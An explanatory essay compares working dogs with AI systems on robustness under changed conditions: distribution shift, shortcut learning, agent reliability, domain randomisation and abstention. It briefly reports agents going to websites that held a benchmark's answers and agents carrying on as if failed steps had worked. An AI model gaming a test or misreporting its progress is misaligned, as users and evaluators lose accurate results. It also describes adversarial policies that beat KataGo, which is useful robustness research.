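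Working explosives teams did much worse in a test reported in *Explosive detection canines in the field* (Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues, 2025). The test used an American standard that requires a team to find 90% of targets, with false alerts on fewer than 10% of the other items. None of the 54 teams that completed at least a day met this standard. The best found 88% of targets, and 46 found less than 70%. The evaluators knew where the explosives were, which if anything should have helped the teams. Four of the six explosives are hard to obtain, and some teams may handle them only once or twice a year.

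The dogs had particular trouble with sealed parcels. At one site, the teams found one explosive in taped boxes 5% of the time on the first day and 67% on the second. At another site, where the boxes were folded shut without tape, the figures were 70% and 100%. The observers noticed that many dogs pushed their noses against the top centre of a box and moved on. This works on an untaped box, but the smell from a taped one escapes at the seams and corners. The dogs had presumably practised with untaped boxes.

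Bunker, Calabrese and colleagues tried to correct this in *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* (2026). All 13 teams recognised the explosive C4 in a simple line-up, but only five had found it in a taped parcel. Most did not recognise TNT even in the line-up, so the trainers taught that first. Having worked out the fault by watching where the dogs put their noses, the trainers then cut holes in the corners of sealed boxes, rewarded the dogs for sniffing there, and made the holes fewer and smaller. After less than half an hour of training per dog, the teams found 16 of 26 targets in parcels, up from 7. False alerts also increased, and because there was no control group, some of the gain may have come from repeating the test.

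### What a working dog takes

Household owners and specialist schools achieve different things. With a few classes, an owner can teach a dog to sit, fetch or stop jumping up, and with more help can teach it to search. Guiding a blind person through traffic takes an organisation. *Using the incidence and impact of behavioural conditions in guide dogs* sets out the programme at Guide Dogs, a British charity that breeds about 1,300 puppies a year:

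| Age | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Birth to 8 weeks | Breeding | Staff accustom most puppies to people and new experiences at a national centre |
| 8 weeks to 12–14 months | Puppy walking | A volunteer raises the dog at home |
| About 14 months | Early training | The dog moves to kennels and learns basic guiding |
| About 18 months | Advanced training | It learns harder guiding skills |
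| About 20 months | Partnership training | It learns to work with its new owner |

Supervised non-experts therefore do much of the upbringing. *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome* followed 1,401 of the charity's puppies, which 54 supervisors visited every month or two. The dogs entered formal training at 14.4 months on average, and those that qualified did so at 22 months.

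*Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models* reports that the share of working dogs of all kinds that fail to qualify is often between 50% and 70%, mostly because of behaviour or temperament, and close to 80% for dogs from shelters. A programme therefore has to start with two or three dogs for each one that qualifies, or five if they come from a shelter. Schools often don't find out that a dog is unsuitable until it is one or two years old, when they have already paid for most of its upbringing.

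Working dogs are reliable partly because schools select them. A school can drop a nervous dog and train its littermate instead, whereas a household owner usually has one dog and has to accept the limits of what it can learn.

About 70% of dogs that qualify with the charity Guide Dogs work until retirement, typically for around eight years, according to *A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors*. The charity withdraws about 14% for health problems and 16% for behaviour. Individual partnerships seem more likely to end early. In *An Investigation of the Complexities of Successful and Unsuccessful Guide Dog Matching*, 36% of 118 pairings ended with the dog going back to the school before retirement age. The two sets of figures are compatible because a dog that fails with one person can still be a good guide dog.

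### What the comparison can fairly claim

Dogs are not robust in every setting, and demanding work needs experts to choose, train and retrain them. These experts work through the dog's behaviour, changing the reward, the surroundings or the size of the next training step, rather than directly editing what it has learnt.

The evidence mostly supports, though indirectly, the claim that a failed lesson rarely disables a dog's other abilities. *A Prospective Cohort Study Investigating the Behavioural Development of Bitches* describes how dogs that leave guide training become pets, companions known as buddy dogs, or other kinds of working dog. In Bunker and colleagues' trial, no team lost the ability to find an explosive it had found before the new lessons. But false alerts rose, which suggests that teaching dogs to respond to fainter smells can make them less discriminating.

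A bad lesson usually leaves the rest of a dog's training intact, but stress, exhaustion or old age may make a dog worse at everything, including tasks it learnt perfectly. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, three of nine detection dogs did no useful work for an unfamiliar handler, and the group as a whole was more distracted and lowered their tails more. A handler interviewed for *Insights from the field* contrasted dogs with a gun, which fires the same for whoever holds it. Karpinsky and colleagues cite an experiment in which dogs' accuracy on weak smells fell from about 87% to below 45% after moderate exercise on a treadmill. Poor health, failing eyesight and slower movement in old age ended 27% of the guide-dog partnerships.

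## Why AI systems fail when conditions change

The explosives dogs that missed targets in taped parcels had presumably practised on untaped ones. AI systems fail in similar ways, often more abruptly. Sometimes their builders left out a fact that everybody knows. Sometimes a system faces situations that differ from those in its training, or it has learnt a shortcut that worked only during training. Sometimes an opponent has searched for an input that makes the system fail.

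### Missing knowledge

Suppose an expert system for treating infections recommends 10 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight. A clerk swaps the age and weight of a four-year-old who weighs 18 kilograms, so the record describes an 18-year-old who weighs 4 kilograms. The program recommends 40 milligrams instead of 180. A nurse would see at once that no such person exists, but the program has no rule about what 18-year-olds weigh because the specialists who supplied its rules never thought to mention it.

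In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) trace this kind of failure to AI's concentration on expertise. Expert systems lack the common sense that people use when they reach the limits of their expertise. Brachman and Levesque define common sense as the ability to use everyday experience to achieve practical goals.

Researchers on Cyc, AI's longest-running project, have spent decades trying to give programs common sense by writing down facts that everybody knows, such as that dead people stay dead and that nobody can pick up an object without being near it. Brachman and Levesque consider this work useful but insufficient. They argue that people do most things by routine and use common sense when something unusual interrupts the routine. A program therefore also has to detect that something is unusual and find the few relevant facts among millions. Even if the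 dosing program stored the normal weight of an adult, something would have to prompt it to look up that weight.

### New situations

A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to think of every fact in advance. But the examples cover only some situations. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used.

Write e(x) for the chance that the system gets situation x wrong, P(x) for how often x occurs in training, and Q(x) for how often it occurs in use. Then:

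error in training = sum over all x of P(x) × e(x)

error in use = sum over all x of Q(x) × e(x)

A system's error rate can rise just because the conditions it handles badly become more common. Suppose that a delivery robot never falls on dry pavement and always falls on ice. If 1% of the pavements in its training were icy, its training error is 1%. In a cold month, when half the pavements are icy, the same robot's error is 50%.

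Training error limits the error in use only if the mixtures of situations in training and in use are similar. If no situation is more than c times as common in use as it was in training, the error in use is at most c times the training error. Ice became 50 times as common, so the limit was 50 × 1% = 50%, and the robot's error reached that limit. If a situation never occurred in training, c is infinite and there is no limit. Developers usually test a system on examples they kept out of its training, but this doesn't expose the problem if those examples come from the same mixture as the training examples.

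Language models learn from so much text that it is hard to say what is new to them, but their results still vary sharply between kinds of work. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 office and customer-service tasks in five fields of business. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated user, follows a written policy and changes records in a database. A program then checks whether the agent changed the right records and no others. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of its attempts at retail tasks and 8.3% at car insurance tasks.

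The retail and insurance tasks both took between four and five actions on average. Li and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with standard shopping procedures, which would make this a case of distribution shift. But the insurance tasks may also be harder regardless of familiarity. Their written policy was more than twice as long as the retail policy. Across 14 models, the average success rate was 59% in retail and 33% in insurance.

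### Shortcuts

A system can also fail because it has learnt the wrong thing from its examples. Suppose a classifier is trained to detect cows in photos, and half its training photos show one. Grass appears in 95% of the photos with cows and 5% of the others. A cow-like shape is clearly visible in 90% of the photos with cows and 10% of the others. A classifier that used only grass would be right on 95% of the training photos, and one that used only shape would be right on 90%.

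If the two clues are independent of each other, both among photos with cows and among those without, a classifier that uses both gives exactly the same answers as one that ignores shape, because grass always outweighs shape. A cow-like shape is nine times as common in photos with cows, while a lack of grass is 19 times as common in photos without them. For a cow standing on a beach, the odds are therefore 9 to 19, which is a 32% chance of a cow, and the classifier answers "no cow".

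Now give the three classifiers 100 beach photos, of which 50 show cows:

| Clues used | Right on training photos | Right on beach photos | Cows found on the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass only | 95% | 50% | 0 of 50 |
| Grass and shape | 95% | 50% | 0 of 50 |
| Shape only | 90% | 90% | 45 of 50 |

The training worked as intended. In photos like those in the training set, a cow-like shape is more likely to be something else when there is no grass. More photos of the same kind would only confirm this, and a test on such photos would give higher scores to the classifiers that fail on photos of cows at the beach.

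Forbus describes a 2018 case in which researchers tested reading-comprehension programs with multiple-choice questions. Some of the programs did almost as well when they weren't given the question. Like the horse Clever Hans, they had learnt an easier way to get the right answers. These programs used the words in a text that tend to go with particular answers.

### Inputs chosen to cause failure

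Unlike ice, an opponent can look for a robot's weaknesses. The opponent chooses Q and can put all of it on situations that the system gets wrong, however rare they were in training. The early examples involved images. Forbus's chapter cites work from 2015 in which changing a few pixels altered how a network classified a scene, and work from 2018 in which small patches on a stop sign made a network classify the sign as a speed limit sign.

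The best-studied case is KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones, and they capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search procedure tries out the moves and applies the network to the resulting positions. KataGo learnt by playing against itself and is far better than human players.

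For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker would lose to a competent amateur, but it gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups and then surrounds the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but keeps estimating that it will very likely win until long after it has lost. The attack worked even when KataGo's search made 10 million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learnt the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

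KataGo's creator, David Wu, gives a likely reason in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group is safe if it encloses two "eyes", empty points that the opponent can't fill. A player can usually tell a real eye from a false one by checking who holds the four points diagonal to it, but this rule fails when a group forms a ring. Rings are very rare in ordinary games, so the network applied what it had learnt from ordinary groups.

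In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. The first, which KataGo's developers had already begun, was to start a small share of the practice games from ring positions. The original attacker, which had won 97% of its games against a 2022 version, then stopped winning. But Tseng and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, using 8% as much computing as the defence had taken, and it won 92% of its games with a slight variation on the same trick. Another attacker won 91% of its games by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

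Next, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker found a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The final version usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing, won 81% of games against it. They also replaced the network with a transformer, the design behind most language models, and ring attacks beat that too. Longer searches made KataGo harder to beat, but one attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when that version made 65,536 visits per move.

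In the undated Go Magic interview, Wu reports that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly because its training includes many more of them. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because groups can interact in too many ways for anyone to supply examples of them all. People, by contrast, usually understand the idea after a few examples.

Some chess models share KataGo's weakness. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports that models trained to continue sequences of chess moves predicted illegal moves when researchers chose the earlier moves to cause such errors.

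### The same task again

Most people who use an AI agent want it to work consistently from one day to the next, and have no opponent trying to make it fail. Even an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, assuming the attempts are independent.

A model's attempts at the same task are not independent. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5, the best model in their test, succeeded on 66.5% of attempts. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, the model would have completed about 0.03% of the tasks all 20 times, but it did so on 47.5% of them. It was unreliable on the remaining tasks, succeeding on about 36% of attempts.

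The smaller model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of attempts, but it completed only 10.9% of tasks all 20 times and failed another 10.7% every time. On the remaining tasks, almost four fifths of the total, it succeeded about half the time. A user could learn which tasks to give Claude Opus 5, much as an owner learns what a dog can do, but one success by the smaller model is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next attempt.

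In the Princeton study of agent reliability, Narayanan measured consistency by running each task five times and scoring it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time would score 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so consistency is useful only when combined with accuracy. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, there was one group of tasks in which 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right on any task. The failures recurred, so trying again would not have helped much.

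Accuracy is still rising faster than reliability. In the latest results of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which include models released up to mid-2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks. Small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a large model has more ways to attempt a task. The researchers also found agents going straight to websites that contained GAIA's answers, and have since blocked them from doing so.

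When Narayanan made agents' software tools fail at random 20% of the time, most models did nearly as well as before. Yet Li and colleagues attribute 80% of failed attempts, on average, to agents that didn't recover after a tool returned an error or a search found nothing. Some carried on as if the step had worked. The results probably differ because an agent can get past a random fault by trying again, but an error caused by its own mistake, such as looking up the wrong order, will recur until it finds the mistake.

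### Different words and different tasks

People rarely phrase a request the same way twice, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that they also add irrelevant details and correct themselves halfway through. To test for this, Narayanan gave agents five rewordings of every task. The most reliable agent on the Princeton tracker kept all of its accuracy when tools failed, but only 84% of it when the wording changed. Scores for the 15 agents ranged from 76% to 96%.

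A robot can appear robust to rewording because it ignores its instructions. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) describes two tests of models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In one, changing the instructions lowered the success rates of ten models by between 14 and 50 percentage points. In the other, neither rewording the instructions nor replacing them with nonsense reduced performance, because the robot made the same memorised movements whatever it was told. A dog that brings the keys in response to every command would also pass a test that only reworded the request for keys.

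Agents that work with text can ignore their instructions too. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of tasks in a simulated household, a science laboratory and an online shop. They replaced only the task description with "xxxx" and told the models they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81% of its responses in the household, 37% in the laboratory and 95% in the shop. In the household, it almost always acted when the next step was obvious from the surroundings, but it acted in only 29% of responses when a choice was still open.

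A person who found a half-finished job might also guess the next step, and would often be right. But an assistant who can ask should check what someone wants before spending their money.

Liu and colleagues then tested what happens when the task changes but the scene stays the same. They trained smaller models on recordings of an agent successfully completing tasks, such as choosing the blue version of a product, and then changed the request, for example to the red version. In most settings, the longer a model had trained, the more often it repeated the old action. Making a model restate the task first didn't solve this. One model correctly wrote that two mobile phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

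This resembles the cow classifier. A model can predict a recorded action from what the user wants or from the usual sequence of steps. If both give the right answer throughout the training data, training does not force the model to use what the user wants.

### Would more data solve it?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects broader training to produce broader abilities. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he defended his "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, held since 2017, that the scale and breadth of training matter more than clever methods. He gave the example of GPT-1, an early language model that learnt from a narrow range of literary text and generalised poorly. Generalisation began to appear in GPT-2, which learnt from a broad sample of the internet. Amodei thinks the same is now happening with reinforcement learning, as developers move from mathematics competitions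 to a wider range of tasks.

Others think AI systems lack something. Brachman and Levesque cite two 2019 books that identify it as common sense, one by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis and the other by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Amodei, similarly argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that any job involves many small judgements that differ between workplaces and from day to day, so developers cannot train a system for all of them in advance. His example is recognising macrophages, a type of immune cell, on slides that one laboratory prepares in its own way. On this view, an AI system has to learn from feedback and experience on the job, and generalise as people do.

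The case for scale is strongest on missing knowledge. In 2021 Brachman and Levesque wrote that people could not correct AI systems by giving them advice, but users of language models now do this all the time. A leading model would very probably notice that 4 kilograms is the wrong weight for an 18-year-old, although nobody wrote a rule about it. Broad training on text has supplied much of the knowledge that Cyc's researchers were writing by hand. But Brachman and Levesque also distinguished between having knowledge and using it at the right moment, and the phone in the drawer is a failure to use it, by a small model after narrow training. Scale may help here too, since GPT-5.6-Sol asked what the task was far more often than the smallest model did in the household and laboratory tests.

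Newer models also handle unfamiliar fields better. On Li and colleagues' insurance tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 65.8% of the time, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.6. The gap between insurance and retail success rates shrank from 60 percentage points to 15. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of this improvement came from a larger model, broader data or practice on similar tasks.

Size is not the whole explanation. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B extra training in their own simulated businesses, its success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. That put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, which has about 100 times as many weights. GPT-6 Astra also did worse than the older GPT-5.4. The result supports Amodei's emphasis on varied practice, but it also supports Patel, because somebody had to build the practice tasks.

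Go is the strongest challenge to the view that more training examples are enough. KataGo trained on many ring positions and still lost to variations that a beginner could learn to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo saw too little variety because it trained by playing against itself. If so, a better training method could help. KataGo's network is also tiny compared with a language model's, so we can't tell from its failures what a much larger network would do.

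More varied training has made many more situations familiar to AI agents. It has done less to help them recognise unfamiliar ones, which is when Brachman and Levesque think they should use common sense. Narayanan asked agents how confident they were after each task. Recent models' stated confidence matches their overall success rate much better than earlier models' did. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks could achieve this by reporting 70% confidence every time, which wouldn't help its user decide which results to check. On the open-ended tasks in GAIA, agents have not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest are worse.

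## What makes a system robust

Builders can't show an AI system every situation it will meet, but they can vary its training more widely, have it check the results of its actions, let it decline when it is likely to be wrong, and limit the damage when it still fails. Legged robots are a good first example because a robot that can't cope with a new surface usually falls over.

### Varied training

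Engineers often train a walking robot in simulation, where it can fall any number of times without breaking. A neural network reads the robot's sensors and sets the angles of its joints. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, adjusts the network's weights. But no simulation matches the world exactly. If the simulated floor always has the same grip, the network may learn a gait that works only on that floor.

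*Domain randomisation* is the usual remedy. Each time the simulated robot restarts, the program draws new values for properties such as friction, the robot's mass and the slope of the ground. If R(w, s) is the reward that a network with weights w earns in a world with settings s, ordinary training chooses w to maximise R for one fixed s. Domain randomisation chooses w to maximise the average of R over a range of s, which favours a gait that works in most of that range.

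The limit on errors under distribution shift shows why this helps. Suppose training covers friction values evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, and the robot then works on floors with friction spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.7. Those floors are four times as common in use as in training, so if nothing else differs, the robot's failure rate in use is at most four times its rate in training. If training had used only a friction of 1.0, the failure rate in training would put no limit on the failure rate in use.

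In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. Training took about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card, with 8,192 simulated copies of the robot running in parallel. They trained two versions of the network with varied body weights and lengths, but varied the friction for only one. On a wet vinyl sheet, that version never fell in ten trials, while the other fell in three of ten. This is weak evidence by itself, because if the three falls had been distributed randomly among the 20 trials, all three would have happened to the version trained without varied friction about one time in ten.

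The difference was clearer on a slope. At an indoor site that imitates the Moon's surface, a version trained without variation did about as well as the others on flat ground, but fell in nine of ten trials when walking across the side of an incline. The version trained with varied friction, also without slopes, sometimes fell and sometimes crossed. A version trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees either crossed or stopped partway without falling.

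Other robots practise with more kinds of variation. In *RPL* (2026), a humanoid trained in simulation with up to 3 kilograms of extra weight, commands delayed by up to 20 milliseconds, and cameras that pointed a few degrees off and lost 5% of their pixels. The four-legged robot in *Teaching a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2026) trained with sensor errors, delays and random shoves. In tests on concrete, grass and loose dirt, it then opened doors, crawled under low obstacles and dug up the ground, all without cameras.

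Randomisation helps mainly with the things that engineers think to vary. The humanoid in *HuMBLE* (2026) developed stiff ankles, which caused no trouble in simulation. On real ground it stumbled whenever a foot landed at an unexpected angle, which happened often, so its builders added random bumps to the simulated terrain. They found the fault by watching the robot, much as the explosives-dog trainers did with their dogs, but fixing it required people who could change the simulation and retrain the network.

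Varied training can also cost skill. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, trained two agents in Animal-AI, a simulated arena for tasks from animal research. One practised only on small mazes with a two-by-two layout. The other practised among randomly placed walls and never saw a maze. Their success rates were:

| Test maze | Agent trained on two-by-two mazes | Agent trained on random walls |
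|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two | 99% | 64% |
| Three-by-three | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled | 55% | 53% |
| Circular | 41% | 39% |

The performance of the agent with varied training fell much less than the specialist's as the mazes became stranger, but the agent never overtook the specialist. A small drop in performance is a poor measure of robustness if performance was low to begin with.

### What animals start with

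Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, argue that AI systems lack the preparation that animals get from evolution and early development. Animals are born with most of the skills they need or acquire them quickly from little experience. This preparation lets them handle a new situation by using what they know about how similar situations usually unfold. A self-driving car without it might treat an empty plastic bag blowing across the road as an obstacle it must avoid.

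Zador and colleagues therefore want researchers to study the brain circuits behind this flexibility and build artificial animals. An artificial animal passes their *embodied Turing test* if its behavior is indistinguishable from a real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They expect that once machines perceive and move as well as animals do, the remaining step to human-level intelligence will be much smaller, because abstract thought appeared late in evolution.

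The walking robots partly support this argument. Naik and colleagues' network practised for 250 million steps, in attempts of at most 1,000 steps each, so it made at least 250,000 attempts before the real robot moved a leg. This is closer to what evolution does for a dog than to what a puppy does in its first weeks. But the network practised in a fairly simple simulation, and nobody had to copy a brain circuit. The proposed order of progress also looks doubtful in 2026, since language models now do a great deal of abstract work without being able to control a body as an animal does. Zador and colleagues may still be right that such control is an important foundation for robustness in the physical world.

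### Acting, checking and trying again

Even a well-prepared robot sometimes slips and has to respond. A system running in a *closed loop* acts, observes the result and chooses its next action accordingly, whereas one running in an open loop carries out a whole plan without checking the results. Naik and colleagues' walking network takes 45 numbers as input, including how the robot's body is turning, which way is down and where each joint is. When a foot slips, these numbers change, and so do the joint angles that the network sets next. The robot dog that opens doors repeats this loop 100 times a second on a small, cheap computer.

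A system can also check whether it is making progress. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025), in a later paper also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, wrote a simple program that heads for the nearest food it detects. If its speed drops to almost zero, which suggests it is stuck, it moves forwards and to the left or right at random until it speeds up again. On a task of collecting ten pieces of food, it did about as well as Dreamer-v3, a learning system with 200 million weights trained on the task for a million steps. The comparison doesn't show how much of the program's performance came from getting unstuck and how much from good steering.

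Software agents can use the same loop. After each action, the agent reads what the tool returned, decides whether the step worked and tries again if it didn't. How much this achieves depends on the check. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that the agent notices a failed one. If the attempts are independent, the agent never mistakes a success for a failure, and it keeps trying until it believes it has succeeded, then:

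chance of success = p / (1 − (1 − p) × d)

An agent that succeeds on 80% of single attempts, and retries whenever it notices a failure, completes about 98% of tasks if it notices nine failures in ten, but only 89% if it notices half of them.

Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent fails some tasks every time. In Li and colleagues' business tasks, the small model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on about half of its attempts. With a perfect check and a clean copy of the database for each new attempt, it would have solved 89.3% of the tasks within 20 attempts. That figure is an upper limit, because a real agent may have changed the wrong records before it notices a mistake, and then somebody has to undo the changes. The agents in this test often didn't recover from errors at all, so they evidently gained much less from retrying than they could have.

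### Knowing when not to answer

An agent that can't solve a task in 20 attempts should say so. *Abstention* means declining to answer or act, or handing the decision to someone else. It works best with good *calibration*, meaning that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

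When a system should abstain depends on how bad a mistake is. Suppose that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses k, and abstaining scores 0. With confidence c, answering scores c − (1 − c) × k on average, which is positive only if c is greater than k / (1 + k). The system should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% confident if k is 1, and more than 90% confident if k is 9. On a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers, k is 0 and guessing scores better on average than abstaining, so training a model to do well on such tests encourages it to guess.

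Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed wrongly on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

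Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate". It leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. It also covers only factual questions, and a model that admits it doesn't know a date may still press on with a task it has misunderstood. But the range suggests that language models can avoid frequent guessing.

Dogs sometimes show how confident they are, even though they can't state it. The detection dogs did this when they lingered near targets that their teams then missed. A handler who recognised this hesitation could have sent the dog back to check.

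### Failing mildly

The robot that stopped halfway across the slope also failed to reach the other side. But it was still upright and could take a new command, whereas a robot that falls over on the Moon has nobody to pick it up. Naik and colleagues did not program the robot that stopped to do so. They suggest that the network may have learnt this in simulation to avoid the penalty for falling.

A *fallback* is a simpler, safer behaviour that takes over when the normal one isn't working. Designing and testing a fallback is better than hoping that training produces one, partly because the right fallback depends on where the system is. Standing still, for example, is sensible on a hillside but dangerous in the middle of a road.

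Animals' nervous systems have built-in fallbacks. Zador and colleagues point out that low-level circuits can act partly on their own when higher ones send no instructions, and they suggest that engineers borrow this design. Naik and colleagues' robot has a similar division between higher and lower levels of control. In one demonstration, a separate program searched for a football and sent the walking network instructions on where to go. If that program crashed, the walking network could in principle still keep the robot upright.

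*Redundancy* means having spare parts or routes, so that one failure doesn't stop the whole system. Connections between brain cells can be so unreliable that only one message in ten gets through. If n such connections carry the same message and fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 65% for ten connections and 99% for 44.

The calculation is unreliable if the parts share a weakness. Five copies of one language model that vote on an answer may all make the same mistake. Even different programs can fail in the same way, as the Go expert showed by beating several superhuman programs with a single trick.

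### Testing machines on animal tasks

Researchers have also tested AI systems on tasks from animal research. In Animal-AI, the agent is a ball that can roll forwards and backwards and turn. It sees through a simulated camera and earns points by touching green and yellow balls, which stand for food. In a detour task, the food is behind a barrier, so the agent has to move away from the food first to reach it. In a hidden-object task, the food rolls out of sight and the agent has to find it. The hardest tasks require the agent to push objects to free the food.

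Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, describe a 2019 competition with 60 teams. The teams had four months to train their agents and could build any practice arenas they liked, but they knew little about the 300 test tasks, each of which had three versions. The results page of the Animal-AI Olympics, as the organisers called the competition, includes these scores:

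| Type of task | Best agent | Average of top ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| Food straight ahead | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Y-shaped maze with a better reward in one arm | 61 of 69 | 76% |
| Lights that go out | 52 of 90 | 44% |
| Detour around an object | 12 of 36 | 12% |
| Food that moves out of sight | 23 of 90 | 9% |
| Objects to use as tools | 10 of 90 | 2% |

Chicks a few days old can keep track of an object that goes out of sight, so not all the tasks these agents failed are hard for animals. Some failures came from gaps in training. On tasks where food rested on a support or fell from one, the better entrants did worse on average than a simple program that steered towards food-coloured pixels. Many of these entrants ignored food in the top half of their view, presumably because they had practised with food on the floor.

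*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 agents from the competition on 40 of the tasks. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents earned 34%. The two groups did about equally well at finding food in the open and choosing the better reward, and both did badly with tools. The children did much better on detours and hidden objects. The children had twice as long for each task, which helped them, but the agents had trained in the arena for far longer.

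Newer learning systems haven't necessarily done better. Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained Dreamer-v3 on one version of every task and tested it on all three versions. It would have come 25th in the 2019 competition, even though the original entrants, unlike Dreamer-v3, had never seen the tasks. The researchers expect longer training and a better sequence of lessons to improve its performance.

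### Why one test is not enough

Comparative psychologists, who compare the abilities of different species, rarely trust a single test, because an animal can pass it for several reasons. In a blog post for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Voudouris retells an 1892 account of a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle with one paw, pressing the latch with the other and pushing with her hind legs. She may have understood the latch, copied people or found the trick by trial and error. Watching her open the same door again wouldn't show which. If the latch were slightly different, a cat that understood the mechanism would probably still open the door, while one that had only learnt the movements would probably fail.

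The same method exposed a weakness in some language models. The models read about a person who sees a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and correctly inferred that the person would expect chocolate. They still answered "chocolate" when researchers made the bag transparent, even though the person could then see the popcorn.

Psychologists therefore test one ability with several different set-ups. They also remove clues such as smells, and often count only an animal's first attempt, before it can learn the arrangement. In a hidden-object test, they might use two screens, one too small to hide the food. An animal that looks behind the small screen probably isn't working out where the food can be. In a similar control, the competition agents' scores dropped when the walls and floor changed colour in a simple food-finding task, which suggests that they had learnt shortcuts.

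An animal can also fail a test despite having the ability being tested. In one hidden-object test for dogs, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often didn't find the treat, so early researchers concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, explain that the container distracted the dogs, which tracked it instead of the treat. Later studies with several independent measures suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

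Language models may have had a similar problem in Animal-AI. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the 40 tasks from the study of children. The models solved some of the easiest tasks but scored close to zero on most of the harder ones, and the children clearly did better overall. Showing the models a worked example made no notable difference.

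But the models had to steer by writing short scripts, such as "turn 180 degrees, then go forward 10", and they received a picture only after each script had finished. A model could turn past the food without seeing it, or aim slightly off and roll past it. To limit costs, Mecattaf and colleagues also restricted each attempt to 30 scripts and gave the models no memory of earlier tasks, whereas the children could learn as they went. The scores therefore depend on both the models' understanding of objects and their ability to steer a ball without seeing where it is going during each script.

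*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* separated perception from reasoning more carefully by presenting many of its tasks as both text and images. The leading models of the time still performed near chance on several classic animal tests, so poor visual perception is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models in both studies are well behind those of December 2026, so their scores can't show how a current model would do.

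## Trainability: learning lasting skills from ordinary users

A system that copes with new conditions can still do a job in a way its user dislikes. Suppose an AI assistant books a traveller on a 7:30 flight because it is the cheapest, and the traveller tells it never to book flights that leave before nine. A trainable assistant learns the rule from one correction, or at most a few, and still follows it a year later. It applies the rule to airports and airlines the traveller never mentioned, but not to trains. It stays as good as before at everything else, including finding cheap flights.

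Dogs only partly meet this standard. They often need many repetitions, and a lesson learned in the kitchen may not carry over to the park, but what they learn tends to last and rarely damages their other skills. How close an AI system comes to the standard depends on how its user teaches it and where the system stores the lesson.

### Teaching by reward

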